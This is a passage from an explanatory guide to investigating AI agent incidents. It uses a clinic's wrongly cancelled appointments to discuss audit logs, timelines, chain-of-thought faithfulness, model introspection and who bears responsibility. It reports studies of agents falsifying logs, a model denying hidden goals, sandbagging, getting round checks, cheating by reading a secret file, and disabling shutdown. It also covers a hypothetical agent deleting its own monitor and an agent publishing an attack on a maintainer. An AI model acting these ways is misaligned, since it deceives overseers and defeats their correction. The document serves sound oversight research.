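4. Responsibility attribution. The record links the effect back through tools and other agents to whoever started the task. It fails if it shows that agent B called a service but not that agent A had delegated the job.
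5. Evidence integrity. Nobody could have changed the record without leaving a sign.

The third condition means that even a long log may not show whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose the clinic requires a person to approve any cancellation of more than ten appointments. If the log has no field for approvals, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent broke that rule. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, and the reviewer should use that word in the findings, because "no evidence of a breach" would suggest that the agent had been cleared.

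The researchers argue that meeting the conditions adds little overhead. A tool that checked each action before it ran and signed a record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a model takes to answer. But the tool recorded only part of the chain of responsibility, and the researchers built it themselves. They have not yet demonstrated all five conditions on a single deployed system. The list works well as a checklist for finding gaps, but it doesn't specify how complete a clinic's log has to be.

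An audit trail is one way to meet several of these conditions at once. Ojewale and colleagues describe it as a chronological record that people and programs can add to, but whose existing entries nobody can change unnoticed. Each entry includes the time, the actor, the type of event, the identifiers of the model and deployment, and the details. Approvals and waivers are also entries, and they name the person who decided and give the reason, which helps with the third and fourth conditions.

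A hash chain protects the order and content of the entries. If *e* is an entry and *h* its hash, then

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length string. Each hash depends on the one before it. If the clinic's supplier quietly rewrites entry 7 after a complaint, the recalculated hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 7 and repeated in entry 8.

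Someone who controls the whole file can still defeat the chain by rewriting entry 7 and recalculating every hash after it, or by cutting off the last few entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still checks out. Depositing the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals makes both changes detectable. Digital signatures also help, provided the person editing the file doesn't hold the signing key.

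A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record. So a reviewer should compare the transcript with at least one log that the agent couldn't access, such as the calendar company's own.

The trail that Ojewale and colleagues built mostly covers changes to the model, such as fine-tuning and deployment. Nian and colleagues object that it has no event types for an agent's tool calls, retries and delegations. A reviewer needs both kinds of record, with shared identifiers to match each tool call to the model version that was live at the time.

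### Writing the timeline

A usable timeline gives each event its own line, a pointer to the source and a status. For the clinic, it might begin like this:

| Time | Event | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 16:10 | The manager writes that Dr Lind is away on Tuesday and asks the agent to clear the diary | Recorded | Transcript, message 1 |
| Mon 16:10 | The calendar returns fourteen appointments | Recorded | Tool result 1 |
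| Mon 16:11 | The model writes that "away on Tuesday" means the whole day | Recorded as text; its influence is unknown | Chain of thought |
| Mon 16:11 | The calendar cancels fourteen appointments | Recorded | Tool result 2; calendar company's log |
| Mon 16:12 | The phone company accepts fourteen text messages | Recorded | Tool result 3; phone company's log |
| Tue afternoon | Eight patients stay at home because of the messages | Inferred | Delivery receipts and attendance list; nobody has asked the patients |
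| Unknown | The agent could have looked up Dr Lind's hours | Unresolved | Nobody saved Monday's permission settings |
| Wed 09:30 | The agent cleared the afternoon because a partial cancellation might have confused people | Asserted by the model | Wednesday's chat; no other support |

An inferred entry must include references to the records it is based on, so that a reader can reject the inference and keep the facts. A statement by the model stays "asserted", however often the model repeats it, until someone finds independent evidence. The reviewer should then note the date the status changed. Reconstructed times also need a label.

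Gruber and Hilgert distinguish what the transcript contains from what the user saw. OpenClaw can store working text and tool details that never appeared on the owner's screen. If the clinic's manager couldn't see the line about the whole day, the timeline should record that, because the manager then had no chance to correct the mistake.

Reviewers will want a language model to help with long logs. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. The researchers used 64 saved cases from an agent working in a simulated bank. In one, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited its source only as "in-3". The researchers asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which record the agent had cited. In 28 of the cases, only a table linking labels such as "in-3" to particular records could show this. The researchers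 first withheld that table, so the right answer was that the evidence didn't settle the matter.

Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of its guesses were correct, so a check of correctness alone would have made it look reliable. Luna guessed in 21 cases. In 11 cases the two models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so agreement between two models is poor corroboration. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 cases and made unsupported claims in the other four.

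A simple program that searched for matching text and looked up the labels made no mistakes, with or without the table. Newer models may guess less, but there's little reason to rely on them for a task that a plain search can do. A model can suggest where to look, but the reviewer should confirm each suggestion with a search and keep the table of labels with the logs.

### Twenty-two silent failures

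Wu's study reports the results of building this kind of account repeatedly for one system, a personal assistant that runs about forty scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and answers through WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the assistant had 22 failures during which all of its automated indicators stayed green for a time, despite 4,286 tests and 827 additional checks.

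Wu's rules require five steps before anyone may fix a problem:

1. Draw the full chain of causes, from the first event to what the user noticed.
2. Identify the trigger, the amplifier and the concealer.
3. Reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allow.
4. Work out why the failure happened now, by finding which harmless conditions coincided for the first time.
5. Turn the lesson into a rule or an automatic check.

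The rules exist partly because Wu develops the system with Claude, which would otherwise move quickly from a symptom to a plausible repair. One problem went through five successive "fixes" when copying a single file would have solved it. An outside reviewer should probably do the third step first, because people who have already drawn a chain of causes tend to look for events that fit it.

The trigger is the event that sets off the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. A fabricated news story illustrates the first two. A nightly job collected notes and asked a model to find patterns in them. The trigger was one malformed character in a web page, which cut a request short and made the server return an error. The amplifier was that the job sent its error messages to the same channel as its results, so the program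 saved "HTTP Error 400" as if it were material from the notes. A second model was then asked to find patterns in a page of error messages, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the owner received as a routine digest. Sending the error messages to a separate channel would have stopped the failure from spreading.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into fluent, false output. In another of the four such incidents, an old system alert had ended up in the chat history, and the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the computer's permissions. In one of the four, the false output came from a backup script instead of a model. When a weekly review failed, the script sent leftover headings in its place and marked the job as a success. The status file concealed the failure,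 so a reviewer who copied it into a timeline would have recorded a success that never happened.

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu suggests that every incident report should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. At the clinic, nobody noticed the mistake from Monday afternoon until the first patient complained, and the calendar's fourteen confirmations helped conceal it.

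The percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems, because they come from one system with one unusually attentive owner and include only failures that somebody eventually found. No independent person checked the classification, and Claude helped write both the post-mortems and the paper. The chains of events are better evidence than the counts, because Wu has published the post-mortems and the code for others to check.

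### How this stage goes wrong

Missing logs are easiest to spot when records come in pairs. A tool call without a result, a jump in the numbering or a retry without a first attempt suggests a gap. Gruber and Hilgert also compare the transcript with the runtime logs. If a call appears only in the logs, someone or something may have tampered with the transcript.

A blocked search can look the same as one that found nothing. The 60-day failure in Wu's study was a backup that the operating system blocked. The same restriction blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the result as "normal/empty". A reviewer should save the error messages from every search and record blocked searches as "access denied". A reviewer can quickly check whether searches are being blocked by searching for something known to be there.

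Another problem is that agents sometimes work under a person's account. If the clinic's agent uses the manager's login, the calendar's log will show that the manager cancelled fourteen appointments. The signs that the agent did it are actions that come faster than anyone can type, activity while the manager was away, and a matching tool call at the same second in the agent's transcript. Shared service accounts are worse, because several agents and people may use the same one. Goli recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, which has to be done before an incident.

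The labels in a transcript can mislead reviewers about who gave an instruction. When OpenClaw's main agent hands a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript shows the instruction as coming from the "user", although no human wrote it. The main agent's transcript contains the call that created the subagent, so the reviewer should check it before attributing an instruction to a person.

Summaries are the hardest to catch because they read better than the records. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw replaces earlier parts of the model's context with a summary and marks where it did so in the transcript. From then on, the model may have been working from the summary rather than the original instruction. The reasoning in a transcript may also be a summary, since several developers return only a condensed version of a model's chain of thought. A phrase such as "all patients notified"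 with no tool result beside it is a warning sign. In the timeline, that claim belongs under "asserted by the model" until the phone company's log shows fourteen deliveries.

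## Finding out why the system acted as it did

The clinic's timeline contains two different reasons for the afternoon cancellations: Monday's note that "away on Tuesday" meant the whole day, and Wednesday's remark about confusing people. Either could be true, or neither, because "why" can ask for three things:

- The cause is whatever made the difference, so that without it the agent would probably have acted otherwise. It could be a phrase in the manager's message, something missing from the calendar's reply or a tendency from training.
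- The chain of thought is the text the model wrote on the way to the action.
- The stated reason is what the model says afterwards, when somebody asks.

A reviewer wants the cause but usually gets one of the other two.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, separated the three by planting a cause. They wrote 50 requests with predictable answers, such as a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always includes Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, worded as if the model had written it, saying that it should leave Einstein out. The reason given was sometimes mild (propagandists had misused Einstein's name) and sometimes extreme (hatred of humans). The expected item appeared in more than 99% of answers without the insertion and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model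 and the type of reason. So text in a chain of thought can influence what a model does.

The researchers then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. These are the shares of replies that gave the planted reason:

| Model | Extreme reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the other replies gave a respectable but false reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. A reply counted only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. But this strict scoring doesn't explain why all three models gave the planted reason much less often when it looked bad. That is worrying because reviewers mostly ask about actions that look bad.

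### What the chain of thought leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what produced the answer. To test this, they usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

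In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited models' reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks.

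Those models wrote out their steps only when prompted to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before answering. Chua and Evans (2025) tested three of these in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that they described influential cues much more reliably than any of the ordinary models in the comparison. Still, in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

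Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied that study's method to 12 open reasoning models, using six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Differences of a few points mean little, because three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

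Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A reviewer who sees only the agent's messages to the user will therefore miss most of the acknowledgements, and should ask the supplier for the full chain of thought.

It is hard to predict which influences a model will leave out of its explanation. The models in the Einstein experiment were less open about the ugly reason, but Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. It describes one common sign, which is that a model changes its line of argument so that it can give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other.

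*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too harsh, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair for reasoning in general, since a model may set out its real steps and omit only what influenced it to take them. But in a review, that influence is often what somebody has to fix. If a line in the system prompt about keeping the diary tidy led the clinic's agent to clear the afternoon, the supplier wouldn't learn what to change from a faithful chain of thought that left out that line.

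A factor that appears in the chain of thought is therefore a good lead. A factor that doesn't appear may still have been decisive.

### Whether a model can observe its own workings

People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access. If language models had it, their stated reasons would contain information that no reader could get from the transcript.

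Belinda Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, makes privileged access one of three conditions for a model that can explain itself:

- Self-consistency: the explanation matches how the model behaves. If the clinic's agent clears whole days to avoid confusing people, it should do so in other cases where a partial cancellation would be confusing.
- Causality: a change in the behaviour brings a change in the explanation, and the reverse. If the developer retrains the model to leave afternoons alone, it should stop describing itself as a model that clears whole days.
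- Privileged access: the model explains itself better than another model could with the same training, computing power and view of its inputs and outputs.

If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy with which model *i* explains model *j*, then model 1 has privileged access when

*A*(1, 1) > *A*(2, 1)

and both models have had equal resources.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model has better access to its own workings than other models do, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes in an overview. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Each model's replies matched its own probabilities no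 better than they matched other models'.

Some apparent successes have a simpler explanation. A model can often identify whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low when it wrote a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that a different model can do this equally well by reading the same sentence.

The most striking positive results came from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. In 2025 he added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Sometimes they did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, objected that the models might only have noticed that something was odd. They ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported internal tampering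 in that condition too, even when they were told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, so their objection may not hold for those.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the inequality on a task close to a reviewer's. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from data about itself and, in a separate run, from data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In related tests on Qwen models, training on written explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

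*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that an introspective report come from the model's internal state and not from clues in text the model has already produced. A model questioned later in an incident review has only the transcript, so even a correct answer about why it acted could have come from reading that transcript.

For now, a reviewer should give a model's account of its own motives about as much weight as another capable model's reading of the same transcript. Getting both is useful because any disagreement between them shows where to test.

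### How training and prompts change the stated reason

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with models trained to break norms of fairness show how easily other people can change the reasons a model gives. The researchers sorted 180 stated reasons from each model by hand, without knowing which training or prompt had produced them. With no special prompt, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. After the norm-breaking training, 85% of its reasons were self-interested, such as protecting a reputation.

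A system prompt that favoured honesty and fairness made all of the retrained model's reasons moral. A prompt that pushed the other way made 85% of the original model's reasons self-interested without any retraining. These percentages are rough because each combination of training and prompt produced only 20 reasons. The size of the effect also varied between models. The retrained Pixtral model gave self-interested reasons about 65% of the time, while the retrained Qwen model still gave mostly moral ones.

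When an agent says that it acted to protect the clinic's reputation, the phrase may come from the supplier's fine-tuning, from the system prompt or from neither. The reviewer can ask the agent again why it acted, once with the original system prompt and once with a neutral one. If the reason changes, the prompt affects the explanation and perhaps also affected the action.

The models trained to break norms also gave the most explicit and internally consistent accounts. In this experiment, a clear account was therefore not a sign of good conduct, although reviewers tend to trust clear accounts.

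### When the model has something to hide

A model may also have instructions to conceal what it is doing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Chloe Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks, each with an added objective it was told to keep secret. In one task it planned a conference trip while booking only American Airlines flights, which were far more expensive. In another it tutored a user while trying to slip in a suspicious link.

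Afterwards the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one saying that it had hidden goals beyond helping the user and one saying that it didn't. They scored the answers with the F1 measure. If *P* is the share of admissions that were true and *R* is the share of secret objectives that the model admitted to having, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0, because it denied having a hidden goal every time.

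The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 simple examples. In each, the model answered a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the examples involved hidden goals or agents, but the F1 score rose to 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. By asking follow-up questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret objective, depending on the task, compared with none before the fine-tuning. When they also supplied an innocent cover story, recovery held up on three of the four tasks.

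Such simple training carried over surprisingly far, perhaps partly because it made the model less obedient to system prompts in general. Confessing meant disobeying the system prompt. After the training, when system and user instructions conflicted, the model followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Chloe Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience was the main reason for the improvement, but they acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate it from honesty.

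In this experiment, the secret objective was in the system prompt, where anyone with the full transcript could have read it. Reviewers should worry most about objectives that a model picked up in training, which wouldn't be written down anywhere and which the model might be unable to put into words. The model's admissions were about what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it, so they don't establish what happened.

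The baseline result matters most for an ordinary deployed model, because if a model ordered to keep a secret always denies having one, a reviewer can learn nothing from its denial. A developer could train a separate copy in this way and have it answer questions about the original agent's transcript. In tests, such a copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it recovered fewer details and was fooled more often by cover stories. Questioning worked best when it started with a choice between two statements and then moved to open questions, and asking about "hidden goals" got more admissions than asking about "harm". OpenAI's confessions have a similar aim.

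### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors it. The agent may have been confused and trying to make the program faster. In that case, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive controls. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, uses this case to argue for what it calls model forensics, which means investigating why a model took a worrying action.

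The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly went against the user's intent. It describes ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when testers fed it defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the material for a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in something a model reads), and it had been trained to ignore those. In another case, models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, but stopped doing so when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. These cases show that the action alone isn't enough to tell a mistake from misalignment. They were chosen to make a point, so they aren't evidence of how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

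*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, recommends reading the chain of thought for possible explanations and then testing them by changing the agent's instructions or surroundings. Nobody knows the true cause in advance, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments. A reviewer can apply the same method by writing down at least four rival explanations before running anything, along with a prediction from each that the others don't share. For the clinic, the list might look like this:

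| Explanation | What it predicts in new runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: the agent mixed up the times in the calendar's reply | It still cancels afternoon appointments when the message says "Tuesday morning", but stops when the reply shows the times clearly | Repair the calendar tool |
| Misread instruction: it took "away on Tuesday" to mean all day | It leaves the afternoon alone when the message says "Tuesday morning" | Make the agent confirm unclear dates |
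| Learned shortcut: training favoured finishing quickly over checking | It looks up Dr Lind's hours when that takes one step, but less often when it takes five | Build in the check and tell the developer |
| Deliberate violation: it knew the afternoon should stand | It cancels the afternoon even after reading the correct hours, and may try to hide this | Withdraw its access |

The transcript comes first because it is easy to check. Monday's chain of thought suggests that the agent misread an instruction. Nothing in the transcript shows that the agent ever saw Dr Lind's hours, which counts against a deliberate violation. The agent may still have taken the shortcut, but only if it could have looked up the hours, and nobody saved Monday's permission settings, which would have shown whether it could.

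### What changing the conditions has revealed

*Why did my model do that*, by Aditya and Gerson, describes a case of a misread instruction in a sandbagging test like the one in OpenAI's work on confessions, where a high score would prevent deployment. DeepSeek-R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs. Its chains of thought repeatedly raised the possibility that the user wanted it to fail, which suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, the explanation that had seemed obvious. When Aditya and Gerson rewrote the materials to make clear that the user didn't want it to fail, the rate fell to 4.2%. The same changes reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. A commenter on LessWrong disagreed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, citing more detailed tests, including tests of its sensitivity to the consequences. The explanation is more secure for R1, because the researchers could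 read its full chain of thought.

A learned shortcut is harder to tell from a deliberate violation. The essay on warning shots describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to save its work after an automatic check. Old errors elsewhere in the code made the check fail. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by getting round the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers tested three explanations:

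- If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If it honestly believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes recommend this when asked what somebody else ought to do. It never did.
- If it knew that the user would disapprove, it should try to hide the shortcut, for example by choosing a narrow review of its work that would miss it. It didn't do this any more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly.

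The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The second conclusion is tentative because the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice of review. In general, a prediction that comes true is better evidence than one that fails, because a badly built experiment can also make a prediction fail.

Reviewers can easily describe a system's conduct to it as somebody else's and ask for its judgment. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable clues, and it often cheated by opening the file that contained the number. When they asked afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time. When they described the same conduct in the third person, it never called the solution legitimate.

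Their most detailed case shows how far stated reasons can differ from causes. Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client was using its product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When asked to justify the edit, it cited protecting investors every time, legal compliance 97% of the time and ethics 84% of the time. But removing the risk to investors lowered the warning rate only to 54%, while replacing the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles lowered it to 35%. Ethics had the largest effect of the three, although the model cited it least often. When made to rank its motives, the model usually put human rights first, so the forced ranking was more informative than the free list.

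A factor that seems irrelevant when tested alone may have an effect that a stronger factor hides. In the same case, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed the rate (65% to 59%), but after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, that move reduced it from 19% to 3%.

Software can now do much of the work of finding out why a model acted as it did. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures what changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match how the code used them. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. In another case, a model helped an employee get round a safety review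 because of an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars, so cost doesn't justify relying on the model's own explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped another model predict which edits would matter. The tools may still be useful where no edit can test the explanation, for example when a reviewer suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

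All of this depends on recreating the situation. The essay on warning shots recommends that companies keep at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. These records may not be enough if the agent was using live services, so the essay suggests having a language model simulate the services' replies. A better option for the clinic's supplier is to build a test calendar with fourteen invented appointments, so that no patient receives a message.

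Suppose the agent leaves the afternoon alone in every run where the message says "Tuesday morning". This supports the explanation that it misread the instruction and counts against confusion about the times. It doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a clear message also removes the need to check. The supplier would then restore the original wording and vary the number of steps needed to look up Dr Lind's hours. If the agent never looks them up, even when doing so takes one step, the finding should be that the agent misread the message and that the tests gave no sign of a shortcut.

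## Deciding who is responsible

A finding that the clinic's agent misread the manager's message explains the cancellations, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for them. "Who is responsible?" combines four questions, which need different evidence:

1. Who contributed to the outcome? The evidence is the timeline, together with tests that change one condition at a time.
2. Who had a duty to prevent it? The evidence is in laws, contracts, job descriptions and policies, and in what each party was able to do.
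3. Who must answer for it? This depends on who has a right to an explanation, and from whom.
4. Who deserves blame, or owes compensation? Blame depends on what people knew and could reasonably have done. Compensation depends on the law, and a party may owe it without having done anything wrong.

The answers can be different parties. Suppose the clinic's contract requires the supplier to make the agent ask for confirmation before it cancels more than ten appointments. The supplier built this step, but one of its product managers removed it to make the agent faster, against an engineer's advice. The clinic's manager contributed to the outcome by writing an ambiguous message. The supplier had the duty to prevent that outcome. The clinic must answer to the patients, who have never heard of the supplier. The product manager deserves most of the blame. The clinic may have to pay for a private appointment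 that one patient booked elsewhere, then recover the money from the supplier.

A reviewer who asked only who caused the cancellations might stop at the clinic's manager, whose message comes first in the transcript.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In that example, one person removed a safeguard, and a contract shows whose job it was to provide it. Often there is no such person. In the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems answerable for all of it.

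*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each component may have worked roughly as its maker intended.

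The parties behind such a system usually see and control only their own components. The maker of the classifier, for example, may not know that a positive result leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with a blended soup that tastes wrong. It is hard to tell which ingredient is at fault, and sometimes the problem is the combination. Every component of the chatbot could therefore pass its own tests while the whole system still produced false reports.

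When many people contribute to a system, each can also blame someone else. An engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* suggested that AI developers could act like an aircraft maker that blames a supplier's part. A reviewer can often learn more by asking who put the components together. In the chatbot case, the employer chose to connect a crisis classifier to its reporting system, so it was best placed to test what a positive result would trigger. The employer may have had the main duty to prevent the false report even if it built none of the components.

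A responsibility gap arises when nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 when writing about machines that learn. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or control what such a machine would do, it seems unfair to blame either of them.

But someone can still be answerable for an AI agent's action when no one is to blame for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that whoever puts an agent to work must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their running example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for her to review. If it sends unpublished results to a journalist despite her sensible rules about confidentiality, she may deserve no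 blame, but her collaborators can still demand to know which rules she set and why she thought they were enough.

Having to explain a decision is a much lighter burden than being punished for it, though it may still seem hard on someone who was careful and unlucky. Without her explanation, nobody could tell whether she had been careful.

### Whether some arrangements make accountability impossible

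*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements of people, companies and machines make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. It compares being accountable with being a company director, a status that comes from an institution's rules and not from expertise alone. Similarly, institutions treat an actor as accountable if they expect it to do what Bovens's definition requires. If an arrangement has no such actor, better logs and standards won't create one.

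The researchers looked for conditions of this kind in 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned them into 20 questions. These include whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed and whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, they found 17 of the 20 conditions.

Their main example is an OpenClaw agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. At least four parties had a part in this:

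- The agent wrote the attack, under an invented human identity with its own blog and social media account.
- The operator had put the agent to work and could have prevented the attack, but remained unidentifiable for over a week.
- OpenClaw's developers had written a default template that told agents "You're becoming someone", and had released the software under a licence that disclaims liability.
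- A model provider supplied the ability to reason and write, but accepted no responsibility for what others did with it.

For that week, the agent was the only party anyone could address. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

The researchers call accountability impossible when no effort to achieve it can succeed under the current arrangement, but they accept that many arrangements can change. If OpenClaw's operators had had to register their agents, for example, the maintainer would have had someone to complain to. The researchers consider accountability impossible in principle only where an actor lacks the necessary capacities, as an AI system does if it can't experience punishment. Even then, a legislature can make a person liable regardless of fault or restrict where the system may operate.

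The total of 17 shouldn't be treated as a score either. Some of the questions, such as whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, would get a "no" for almost any AI system. The researchers also chose an unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources.

### Assigning duties before the agent acts

If no one is answerable for an agent's actions, the obvious remedy is to name someone before the agent starts work. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes an authorisation record for security tests of powerful agents, which the responsible people sign before the test begins. The record includes the objective, model and version, approved targets, tools and credentials, network routes, duration and budget, monitoring, stop conditions and responsible roles.

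A clinic could use a shorter version:

- Objective: cancel or move appointments when a doctor is absent.
- System: the model version and the supplier's release number.
- Permissions: read the calendar and the staff hours, cancel up to ten appointments at a time, and text the patients concerned.
- Stop conditions: the times of the absence are unclear, or the request covers more than ten appointments.
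- Monitoring: the practice manager sees the list of cancellations before any message goes out.
- Responsible people: the practice manager approves the permissions, a named engineer at the supplier keeps the stop working, and the clinic's director informs patients and leads the review if something goes wrong.
- Expiry: the record lapses after six months or when the model changes.

Under these rules, the agent should have stopped before cancelling fourteen appointments. If it hadn't stopped, the reviewer would have known whom to ask about it.

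The rules must be explicit because an agent lacks the background that an employee brings to a job. A new receptionist knows that a clinic doesn't want to cancel appointments without a reason, and a manager who doubts this can check by talking to the receptionist. Baum and colleagues point out that talking to an AI agent doesn't guarantee that its underlying tendencies will change.

They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which lead a reviewer to different people. At the clinic, the written rules might leave out half-day absences (specification), or the supplier might fail to build the rules into the agent's settings (translation). The agent might break a rule it received (compliance), or nobody might read the logs afterwards (inspection).

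A signature achieves little if the person who signs can't influence what happens. Raftari warns about people who routinely approve requests without examining them, and about alerts that arrive too late. An operator can test for the first problem by including a forbidden request among ordinary ones and checking whether the approver rejects it. To test for the second, the operator can compare how quickly harm could occur with how long it takes to notice and stop it. The clinic's agent sent fourteen texts within about two minutes of the manager's message, so a manager who checked for alerts every hour would almost certainly have been too late to stop them.

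Raftari has proposed experiments but hasn't yet shown that this scheme reduces incidents. The record doesn't settle who is legally liable, and it wouldn't help with an anonymous operator who never signs a record. For an ordinary company, though, it provides evidence of people's duties that dates from before anyone had a reason to shift the blame.

### Whether the model's own answer counts

When asked who is responsible, a model will readily answer, and it sometimes names itself. People disagree about how much weight to give such an answer.

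On one view, giving reasons is part of being responsible. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* explains why this view is appealing. Before language models, anyone who could explain an action could also be held to account for it, so nobody had a reason to separate the two. A model that can explain and justify its conduct also seems to meet part of Bovens's definition.

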